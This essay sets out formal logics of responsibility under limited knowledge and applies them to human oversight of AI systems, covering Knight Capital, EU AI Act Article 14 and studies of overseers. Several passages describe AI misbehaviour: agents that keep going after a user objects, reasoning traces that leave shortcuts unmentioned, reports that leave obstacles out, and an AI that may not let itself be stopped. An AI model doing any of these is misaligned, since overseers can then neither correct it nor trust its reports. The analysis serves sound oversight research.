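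Suppose the long straw is on the left and Bob pulls the one on the right. He would have won by pulling the left one, so he had a strategy to prevent his defeat and is counterfactually responsible for it. This conclusion is hard to accept because Bob, like the robber at the keypad, had only uninformed influence.

Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, points out that Bob is also responsible for *seeing to it* that he loses, because pulling the short straw made his defeat certain. This conclusion is no more plausible than the first. Naumov accepts that both kinds of responsibility require knowledge. The agent must have known which action would prevent the outcome or, for seeing to it, that the action taken would make the outcome unavoidable.

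Such a condition is easy to state too weakly. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) holds a group responsible only if it could have avoided the outcome given what it knew. However, its formal definition requires only objective ability. Bob has this ability because "always pull the left straw" works when the long straw is on the left, so the definition, read literally, still makes him responsible for losing.

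Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, use a condition that does excuse him. They write B_C φ for "group C is blamable for φ", which is true if:

1. φ is true, and
2. C had one joint action that would have prevented φ from every starting state that C could not rule out by pooling its members' information.

In their example, a driver approaches a crossing as a self-driving truck with failed brakes comes from the side. If the truck is fast, she can avoid a collision only by slowing down, and if it is slow, only by speeding up. She can't judge its speed, so she slows down, but the truck is slow and they collide. She isn't blamable, even though speeding up would have saved her, because neither action works in both cases. A self-driving car that slowed down after receiving the truck's exact speed by radio would be blamable.

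Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find the driver responsible. Criminal law usually requires a "guilty mind" as well as a guilty act, and she has at most committed the act. Some offences carry strict liability, which needs no guilty mind, so the law doesn't always excuse ignorance. Their definition is meant for blame, where the case for excusing ignorance is stronger.

Under the definition, an agent can be blamable for an outcome without knowing that it occurred. A murderer who never learns that his victim died is still blamable for the death. But a group that is blamable for an outcome must have known in advance that it would be blamable if the outcome came about. This is one of the logic's axioms, B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ), where K_C stands for what the group knew before it acted.

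### Three ways to calculate who could have prevented it

The truck example has a single round of choices. For decisions with several steps, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* defines three sets of states, called win, uwin and ewin. Each set belongs to one agent and one outcome, and one builds it backwards. Start with the final states that have the outcome, then keep adding earlier states until the rule for that set adds no more:

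- **win:** Add a state if the agent has an action there that leads into the set whatever the others do.
- **uwin:** Add a state if the agent has one action that leads into the set from that state and from every state the agent can't distinguish from it.
- **ewin:** Add a state if it meets the condition for uwin, or if *every* action the agent could take there leads into the set.

For Bob and the outcome "Bob gets the seat", the results are as follows.

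| State | In win? | In uwin? | In ewin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has not yet arranged the straws | Yes | No | No |
| Long straw on the left | Yes | No | No |
| Long straw on the right | Yes | No | No |
| Bob has pulled the long straw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob has pulled the short straw | No | No | No |

All three sets start with the state in which Bob has pulled the long straw. The rule for win then adds the two states in which he chooses, because "pull left" works in one and "pull right" in the other. It also adds the first state, because both of Alice's arrangements lead to a state already in the set. (Naumov and Tao omit the first state from their list, but their definition includes it.) The rule for uwin adds nothing, because Bob can't distinguish the two arrangements and neither action works in both. The extra rule for ewin doesn't help him either, because one of his two actions loses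 in each arrangement.

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the path to it passed through a state in the agent's win set for the *other* outcome. Replacing win with ewin gives *epistemic responsibility*. If Bob loses, he is counterfactually but not epistemically responsible.

Drawing Straws doesn't show why anyone needs ewin as well as uwin. Suppose a traveller has to deliver a letter in a northern city. She can board a night train going north or south, and on either one she will sleep, wake in the dark and not remember which train she took. Nothing she does on board changes where the train goes. If she arrives in the northern city, she will recognise it and know how to deliver the letter, but if she arrives in the south, it will be too late.

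On the northern train, she doesn't know how to get the letter delivered, because for all she knows she is on the southern train, where no action would help. So the northern train is not in uwin, and since boarding it leads to a state outside the set, the station isn't in uwin either. But at the station she did know what to do, which was to board the northern train and put up with a confused night. If she took the southern one, we would hold her responsible.

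The extra rule for ewin gives this answer. The northern city is in the set because she knows what to do there. Every action on the northern train leads to the city, so the train is in the set too, and so is the station. Naumov and Tao use a more abstract example with the same structure, where an agent deliberately enters a state of confusion, knowing that anything she does there will lead to a place where she knows how to act.

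This rule never by itself makes people responsible for what they did while confused. If every action in a state leads into ewin, the path cannot leave ewin there. A path that ends in the wrong outcome must leave ewin somewhere, and it can do so only at a state where some action would have kept the agent in ewin from every state she couldn't rule out. The traveller can therefore leave ewin at the station or in the northern city, but not on the train.

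The difference between uwin and ewin matters for agents who forget or who have to act as if they had forgotten. For example, a judge may tell a jury to ignore a witness, or an employer may tell a selection committee to ignore anything that isn't in the application. With perfect recall, the traveller would remember which train she had boarded, so she could tell the two trains apart, and uwin would already contain the northern train and the station.

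### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

If Bob loses, Alice isn't epistemically responsible for his defeat, because she couldn't make him pull the long straw. Nobody is responsible if he wins, either. Naumov and Tao call an outcome for which no single agent is responsible a *responsibility gap*, and every outcome of Drawing Straws is one. That may be one reason people use it to settle ties.

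A responsibility gap can also arise when everyone knows everything. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider a case where both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible. This is true even if the board decides first, because the board can't guarantee clemency and the governor can't grant it once the board has refused.

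Naumov and Tao prove that, with full information and only two possible outcomes, Yes and No, a procedure has no gap if and only if every path through it passes a state with a *dictator*. An agent is a dictator at a state if the agent can secure Yes from there and can also secure No. They call such a procedure an *elected dictatorship* because different paths may have different dictators.

In one of their examples, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or pass it to a committee of three that votes in secret. No committee member can secure a result alone, so none is ever responsible. The dean could have secured either result at the start, and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

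An elected dictatorship has no gap, because the dictator could have prevented whichever outcome occurred. For the converse, suppose a procedure has no gap but one path contains no dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of that path, so there is a first state on it from which some agent, say Ann, can secure some outcome, say Yes. She can't also secure No, or she would be a dictator. If she now acts to secure Yes, nobody else can secure No, and the others can act so that she never becomes able to secure No. The procedure then ends in Yes, and from Ann's state onwards nobody could have prevented it. Since there is no gap, somebody must have been able to secure No before that state. But Ann's state was the first on the path from which anyone could secure anything, so every path must contain a dictator.

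When information is hidden, "can secure" may or may not include knowing how. Naumov and Tao therefore define two further kinds of dictator:

| Kind of dictator | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | In ewin | In ewin |
| Semi-epistemic | In ewin | In win |

An epistemic dictator comes close to passing the two-sided test of control, while a semi-epistemic dictator knows how to secure one outcome and has only uninformed influence over the other. If every path in a procedure has an epistemic dictator, no outcome has an epistemic gap, and if no outcome has an epistemic gap, every path has at least a semi-epistemic dictator. Neither converse holds. Some procedures without gaps have a path with no epistemic dictator, and some procedures with a semi-epistemic dictator on every path still have gaps.

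A small change to Drawing Straws shows that semi-epistemic dictators are not enough. Bob may now concede the seat to Alice instead of pulling a straw. He knows how to lose, because conceding gives Alice the seat wherever the long straw is. Pulling one of the straws would win him the seat, but he doesn't know which one. So he is a semi-epistemic dictator on every path.

| What Bob does | Who gets the seat | Who knew how to prevent this? | Who knowingly made it certain? |
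|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the long straw | Bob | Bob, by conceding | Nobody |
| Pulls the short straw | Alice | Nobody | Nobody |
| Concedes | Alice | Nobody | Bob |

Epistemic responsibility depends on the third column, so there is a responsibility gap when Alice wins. The gap is reasonable if Bob pulls the short straw. It is much less so if he concedes, because he gives the seat away on purpose and escapes responsibility only because he had no sure way to win it. Adding responsibility for knowingly seeing to an outcome, shown in the last column, closes the gap when Bob concedes and leaves it only when he pulls the short straw.

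Naumov and Tao show that a procedure can avoid gaps without an epistemic dictator. In their example, there is a path on which nobody ever knows how to secure both outcomes. All these theorems depend on there being only two outcomes. With a third, such as "Maybe", one agent may be able to prevent each outcome separately, and so be responsible for all of them, without being able to secure any.

Gaps are also hard to find. Jiang and Naumov show that checking that a procedure has no gap is Π₃-complete when a logical formula describes the procedure, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order. The class Π₃ contains questions of the form "for all, there is, for all", and its hardest problems are believed to be harder than those in NP. Here the question is whether, for every bad course of events, some agent had an action that would have prevented it, whatever the others did later.

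### Responsible groups

One response to a gap is to hold a group responsible and then divide the responsibility among its members. Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate this with four leaders who visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of a poison, and W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of its antidote. One gram of either cancels one gram of the other, and an excess of 4 grams of either is deadly. All four secretly drop their pills into the king's wine. The wine then contains 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the 4-gram excess of antidote kills the king.

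No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival, but several groups could have. Four of these groups needed every member to do so: N and S; E and S; W and S; and N, E and W. For example, if neither N nor S had added a pill, the wine would have contained at most 3 grams of either substance. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a standard method that averages how much each member adds to the groups he might join. S gets half of the responsibility and the others get a sixth each.

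Holding a group responsible can also close responsibility gaps that come from ignorance, but the result is sometimes odd. In the truck example, suppose we treat the truck's computer as a second agent that knows the truck's speed. The computer can't brake and the car's driver doesn't know what to do, so neither is blamable alone. Together they know the speed and can avoid the collision, so the pair is blamable by Naumov and Tao's definition. That is reasonable if the computer could have told the driver the speed. But in the original example, the truck sends a distress signal that her car can't receive. The definition uses distributed knowledge, so the pair is blamable even if they had no way to communicate.

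### Choosing not to know

If ignorance is an excuse, people have a reason to stay ignorant. A manager who suspects that a product is dangerous may prefer not to read the test results, and someone signing a form may prefer not to ask what it authorises. Naumov notes that one can stop agents from being responsible by denying them information. He treats this as a useful tool, but it would also suit an organisation that wanted nobody to be responsible. In his example, three cars choose actions one after another and crash only if all choose the same one. If the second car has no information about the first car's choice, only the third is responsible for a crash, and blame can't be shifted between the cars.

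The usual reply is that people can be blamed for such outcomes because of an earlier choice. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed people who do harm because an earlier "benighting act", such as a doctor's failure to read a journal, left them ignorant. Similarly, many courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it.

Epistemic responsibility as defined captures part of this reply, because it depends on every state on the path and not just the last choice. Suppose Alice has to show Bob the straws if he asks. Once he has seen them, he knows which one to pull, so ewin contains the states after he has looked. Asking leads to one of those states wherever the long straw is, so ewin also contains the states in which he decides whether to ask. If he doesn't ask, pulls the short straw and loses, the path has passed through one of these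 states, so he is responsible for losing even though he didn't know which straw to pull when he made his choice.

When a model begins at the crossing, the single-round definition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* can't distinguish a driver who switched off her radio receiver to avoid distractions from one who never had a receiver. Whether the first driver's ignorance excuses her therefore depends on how far back the model goes.

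The formal version of tracing is too lenient in some ways, even though it includes earlier choices. It makes an agent responsible only if learning would have led to guaranteed prevention. Suppose an allergy test misses one case in a hundred. Under this version, a doctor who skips the test and then gives the wrong treatment isn't epistemically responsible for the harm, because even with the test she couldn't have been certain of preventing it. Most of what people can learn before acting is uncertain in this way.

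Requiring that agents know how to prevent an outcome also excuses people who keep information from others. Suppose Alice can mark the long straw for Bob but doesn't, and he loses. Bob is excused because he didn't know which straw to pull, and Alice is excused because he might have ignored the mark. The two are responsible as a pair, but that hardly helps us decide whether Alice should have marked the straw.

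In other cases the definition is far too strict. The driver at the crossing didn't know how to avoid the truck, but at breakfast she had known a sure way to avoid colliding with it, which was to stay at home. If the model includes breakfast, she is epistemically responsible for the collision. The clause "at some point on the way" makes Bob responsible when he refuses to look, but it also makes everyone responsible who could have avoided a harm by doing nothing. Naumov suggests that limits on the cost of a preventive strategy may matter. Such limits would help here, since we can't expect people never to drive, but Bob loses nothing by asking to see a straw.

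Tracing blame back to earlier choices also has to stop somewhere. If a doctor didn't read the journal because she didn't know it contained anything important, her failure to learn was also due to ignorance, and we have to look for an even earlier choice. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that people are to blame for acts done in ignorance only if those acts result from an earlier choice they were fully aware was wrong, and that we can rarely be confident there was one. A formal model avoids this regress only because it has a first state, which its author chooses.

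### Foreseeing an outcome

Unlike Bob, who knows that he may lose if he doesn't look, the driver at breakfast has no particular reason to expect a truck with failed brakes. At that point she knows how to prevent the collision but doesn't foresee it, and when she later foresees a possible collision at the crossing, she doesn't know how to prevent it. It seems fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she could foresee it and know how to prevent it at the same time.

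In *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Tao and Zhang (2025) study foresight separately. They start from accidents such as the one in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road. By their account, the system detected her six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object. It did not determine that it needed to brake until 1.3 seconds before the impact. It relied on the safety driver to step in but could not alert her, and she was watching television on her phone.

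The reasoning about Bob and the straws implies that the safety driver's ignorance does not excuse her if watching the road would have let her stop in time, because she knew how to watch it. Tao and Zhang focus more on what the car should have done. They argue that a system that foresees a possible harm should warn someone who may be able to prevent it, even if the system is uncertain.

Their logic has an operator A for this ability. Each agent has a set of states that its knowledge leaves open and a possibly smaller set that fit its *cognition*, meaning roughly its sensor readings and their interpretation. The formula Aₐφ is true if agent a has an action that leads to φ in every state that fits a's cognition. Know-how is stricter, because the action has to work in every state that the agent's knowledge leaves open, including the actual one. The states that fit an agent's cognition may not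 include the actual one, so a car that misreads a school bus's stop sign may "foresee" that driving on is safe when it isn't.

Two axioms connect this ability with knowledge. Under the first, Aₐφ → KₐAₐφ, an agent with the ability knows that it has the ability, and so is in a position to give a warning. Under the second, Kₐ(φ → ψ) → (Aₐφ → Aₐψ), an agent that foresees an outcome also foresees its known consequences. If a car foresees that it will keep driving and knows that it will hit a pedestrian if it does, it also foresees hitting the pedestrian.

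The formal definition doesn't quite match this reading. Tao and Zhang describe A as the ability to foresee where the *current* action leads, but the formula requires only that *some* available action lead there. A car driving safely beside a wall could steer into it, so the car counts as foreseeing the collision and, by their rule, should alert the driver. A useful warning system would have to test the action the car is actually taking, and a theory of blame would have to do the same, since the driver at breakfast also had some available action that would have led to a collision.

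With that correction, foresight adds two things to knowing how to prevent an outcome. It gives a reason not to blame the driver for leaving home, since nothing she perceived at breakfast indicated that driving would end in a collision. It also means that agents that can't prevent a harm themselves can be responsible for warning others. A truck with failed brakes can't stop, but its computer can foresee the danger and tell others the truck's speed, which may be enough for them to know what to do.

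Foresight in Tao and Zhang's sense is still all or nothing, because the action has to lead to the outcome in every state that fits the agent's cognition. A safety driver who looks at her phone can foresee a risk of death, but she doesn't foresee a death in this sense, since nothing happens on most trips. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) propose a logic that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge. Such a theory could distinguish the small risk everyone takes by driving to work from the much larger risk of not watching the road.

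## Human overseers of AI systems

The safety driver in the Uber car was an *overseer*, a person with the authority and the technical means to stop, correct or approve what an AI system does. Overseers usually have counterfactual influence, because somebody has given them a brake, a stop button or a form to sign. To get the result they want, they also have to know which powers they have, what the system is doing, and what each intervention would do.

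Some overseers are wrong about their powers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported failures, covers 42 incidents in which users failed to correct agents that had relatively little autonomy. In 25 of them, the agent received the user's objection but continued its mistake or made it worse. The ownership logic describes agents that are unsure what they control. These users may instead have been sure and mistaken, which is worse because they would have had no reason to look for another way to stop the AI agent.

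Other overseers don't know what the system is doing. In another incident from the same collection, an agent made by the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorised users and let in unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Anyone who had noticed the fault could have held back the application, but the faulty check looked finished.

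An overseer who has the power to intervene and can see that something is wrong may still not know what her intervention will do.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an error in its own trading software. The program, called SMARS, was automated but not modern AI. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

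SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, activated by the same software flag. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order was complete.

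SMARS made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes for 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

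While the orders continued, the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, it removed the new code from the seven servers where the code was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, and the losses grew.

The choice resembles the robber's. The table reduces it to two possible diagnoses.

| Action | If the new code is at fault and the old code is harmless | If the old code is still running on one server (the actual case) |
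|---|---|---|
| Remove the new code from seven servers | Stops the unwanted orders | Spreads the fault to seven more servers |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | Spreads the fault to one more server | Stops the unwanted orders |
| Disconnect SMARS from the market | Stops the unwanted orders | Stops the unwanted orders |

Staff who could not tell the two cases apart had only uninformed influence as long as they tried to repair the code, because each repair would work in one case and do harm in the other. Disconnecting SMARS would work in both, so staff could do it without knowing which case they faced.

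By the logicians' definition, the staff knew how to stop the orders as soon as they knew the orders were unwanted. But they could not quickly find out where the positions in the account came from, and disconnecting a system that handled at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares would have been expensive if nothing was wrong. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance "as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, with a penalty of $12 million (SEC press release, 2013).

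### What theories and laws require

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, how she can influence it and what would follow if she did.
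- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which may be too much to ask of someone whose job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Epistemic access includes all three kinds of knowledge that an overseer may lack, but she only needs to know enough to achieve her objectives. A Knight employee who disconnected SMARS without knowing why it was misbehaving would have met this condition.

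Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their view an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. She does not have to pass the two-sided test of control, because she may be able to stop a system from doing harm without being able to make it do its job.

*Meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, also sets conditions for the system itself. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains why people wanted something stricter than a "human in the loop". A person can be in the loop without being able to influence the system or understand it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

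- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Knight's eighth server failed the tracking condition. A customer has no reason to keep buying shares once the order is complete, but the server kept buying them. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

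Ratti notes that the conditions have to hold only for some of the people involved. The tracing condition can therefore hold when an engineer at the developer understands a system but the operator with the stop button doesn't. If the two cannot talk when something goes wrong, though, the operator may not know what to do.

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

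- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or press a stop button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

These points cover the overseer's powers and her view of the system, but none expressly requires her to be able to predict what an intervention will do. The phrase "in a safe state" partly makes up for this, because she has little to predict if stopping is always safe.

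Article 14 does not apply yet. For systems with the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. As the National Law Review reports, an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. A standard for overseers' knowledge would be hard to write because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, it is still difficult to say when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

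### How well people supervise AI

Recent experiments suggest that overseers often lack the knowledge these rules assume. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, even when they were highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

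Someone who looks only at the checks cannot tell correct code from silently defective code. Participants could have told them apart by running a suitable test, much as Bob could have asked to see the straws. But a person has to suspect a defect before she looks for it, and a successful check removes the suspicion. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

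In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three tasks and could correct it while it worked.

| Task | Wrong results | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 | 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 | 10 |
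| Calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 | 12 |

The one mistake with the pizza order shows how an overseer can lose track of what a system is doing. A participant added two side dishes, and the agent's log recorded three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two items.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but made no meaningful difference to how often they judged the answer correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that how well informed an overseer feels is a poor measure of what she knows.

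Experts also miss errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12 per cent of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. The agents caught many of the rest, either in their own work or in each other's. The person also noticed things the agents had missed, such as that the measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 millimetres although the settings allowed steps of 0.01. The agents mostly found problems in code and logs, while the person could see that a result made no physical sense.

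Having an AI explain itself can help overseers only if they read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports on a study whose designers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the participants did not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who make judgments while looking at an AI's answer, and concludes that it is hard to help them when the AI is right most of the time but not always. When an AI is rarely wrong, people have less reason to stay alert and check its answers.

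An AI system can also take options away instead of explaining more. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people ten videos of a delivery drone that got into difficulty. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action, and a simulated AI system left them six, four, two or only one option. In the first nine videos, it never removed the right one. People with a single option made better decisions than everyone else, as one would expect. But people with two options did not do significantly better than people with six. Removing four bad options apparently did not help them enough to see which of the remaining two was good.

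The tenth flight ended in a crash whatever the participant did. Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash and rated their knowledge and causal contribution lower. Their answers seem accurate, since the AI had in effect taken over the decision. They could still reject that option, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, and the other groups rejected all of theirs even less often. Rejection was probably rare because doing nothing doesn't make a drone in difficulty safe.

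### The same powers with a narrower view

An overseer's knowledge can also shrink after she starts the job, without any change in her powers. Many AI agents show a record of their reasoning and actions so that people can check the work. But as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, an AI's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. An update to the model could widen this gap without changing anything else about the overseer's job.

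Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, both before and after the change, and an overseer rejects any work whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the change, about 11 shortcuts go unmentioned, so 11 of the 911 pieces of work she approves contain a shortcut, or 1.2 per cent. After the change, about 36 go unmentioned, so 36 of the 936 pieces she approves contain one, or 3.9 per cent. The risk in each piece of work she approves has more than tripled, although she has the same right to reject it and its reasoning looks as clean as before.

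In the extreme case, where the model never mentions a shortcut, the overseer can only approve everything or reject everything. "Reject the work if it contains a shortcut" is still a function from states to actions, but it is no longer a uniform strategy for her, because it requires different actions in states she cannot tell apart.

A model could also leave out of its report obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A manager who doesn't know about the missing file can still send the report back, but she has no reason to. Such omissions are hard to notice, and therefore to correct, for someone who reads only the model's own account of its work.

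### Telling the overseer more

There are two ways to help an overseer who has only uninformed influence: give her information that rules out some of the states she considers possible, or give her a new action that works in all of them.

Information helps only if it separates states that call for different actions. Knight's staff needed to know which server was sending the orders, not more about the stocks they were trading. The difference also has to be easy to notice. In the experiments, people found defects that made a check fail but missed defects that they could have found by reading more closely. So a new automatic test may help an overseer more than a longer explanation. Even access to a model's weights, which gives her all the information there is, gives her no quick way to find the part she needs.

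When she can't check an answer, she may still know how often the system is right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses whether people should then replace their own judgement with that of a more reliable AI. The argument in favour is that mixing a better judgement with a worse one lowers accuracy on average. Against this, Lange argues that the AI may not have considered everything the person knows, and that an opaque system shows few signs when it goes wrong. He proposes that people treat its output as one weighty reason among others. They should normally follow it, but think again in any of these cases:

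- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself;
- there is evidence that it makes systematic errors;
- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
- the person has evidence that the AI probably did not consider.

This advice is sensible for anyone who can recognise these cases, but it doesn't help with a silent defect, which may occur in a familiar domain with no dissenting expert or contrary evidence. In that case, an overseer who follows Lange's rule would defer to the AI, as most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* presumably did.

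### An action that is safe in every state

The other remedy is to change her options. Suppose a system may have any of 16 equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and a wrong repair does harm. To pick the right repair with certainty, the overseer needs 4 bits of information about the fault. If she also has a stop button that leaves the system in a safe state whichever fault it has, she needs none. The highway was this kind of option for the driver who didn't know the weather, and disconnecting SMARS would have been one at Knight.

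A safe stop tells her what to do about an unknown fault, but she still has to decide when to use it. If stopping were free, she could keep the system switched off, but then there would be no point in having it. Suppose stopping costs B whether or not anything is wrong, leaving a faulty system running costs H, and the probability of a fault is p. On average she does better to stop if

pH > B, or equivalently p > B/H.

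If an undetected fault is 50 times as bad as a stop, an overseer should stop the system whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2 per cent. She doesn't need to know the cause of the fault, but she does need a rough estimate of that probability. An overseer who reads the model's reasoning may not have one. If a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention is 50 times as bad for her as rejecting a piece of work, she should approve clean-looking work when the risk is 1.1 per cent but not when it is 4.3 per cent. She can't tell from the work which of these risks she faces.

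Some AI systems cannot be stopped safely because people depend on them. For example, an AI system might adjust a ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If an alarm sounds, the nurse might not know whether the settings or the sensor is wrong, but switching the ventilator off would kill the patient in either case. Similarly, participants in Faas and colleagues' study could not make the drone safe by refusing to act.

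Designers can sometimes create a safe action where none exists. A hand-operated pump, for example, would let the nurse keep the patient breathing whether the settings or the sensor is at fault, but only while somebody present can use it. Dissanayake and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", a 1983 argument that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over when it fails. A hospital that has relied on automatic ventilation for years may have a fallback on paper that nobody can carry out, which would be a pseudo-option. The only good way to find out is to have staff practise the fallback.

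A stop may also come too late. When Knight's orders ended, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its losses came from these positions, so each minute of delay made the stop less valuable. In some incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, agents completed consequential actions before anyone could reasonably react, so even a perfect stop button would have been useless. The overseer must also keep control of the button, and the off-switch game showed that an AI with its own reasons to act may not allow this.

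### Rules written before the agent acts

An overseer who can't react in time may be able to set limits beforehand. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI agents must partly take this form. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each reply would save her little work over writing them herself, but if she only reads summaries later, she may discover harm after it is done.

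Some harms also become visible only across many actions. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it may have a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent may turn away mostly students who need supervision. The research leader would object to this pattern, though she might have approved each refusal.

Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It sets out:

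- the purposes the agent is to pursue;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

After each period of work, the overseer compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. The hand-back conditions still let her intervene in particular cases, so the agenda supplements the stop button. Baum and colleagues describe this procedure as a way of meeting the tracking condition for long-term reasons. A self-driving car would fail that condition if it responded perfectly to every junction and pedestrian but ignored its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

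### Does writing rules need less knowledge?

A rule written in advance is a strategy that somebody else carries out, so it has to be uniform for the agent that follows it, not for the person who writes it. Someone who doesn't know the code of a safe can still tell a clerk who does to open it. Similarly, the research leader can write "never decline a student's request for supervision without asking me" without knowing which students will write or when, as long as the agent can recognise a student's request.

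An overseer who instructs an AI agent in advance has to anticipate the many situations it may meet. Twenty yes-or-no features of a message allow more than a million combinations. She also has to know whether the agent can tell the relevant situations apart, whether it understands her words as she does, and whether it will comply. An overseer who intervenes in a single case can ignore most of this, because she has the case in front of her.

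Baum and colleagues don't expect her to foresee everything. Much of the agenda comes from her role, such as the duty to supervise students or keep unpublished work confidential, and she can find the gaps by inspection. This is learning by trying, with the same limits as the robber's search for the code. She has to survive the early errors, see their results and be able to apply what she has learned to similar cases. A pattern of declined meetings meets these conditions fairly well, but an unpublished manuscript sent to the wrong person doesn't, because she can't call it back. The first version of the agenda therefore has to include the right restrictions on irreversible actions.

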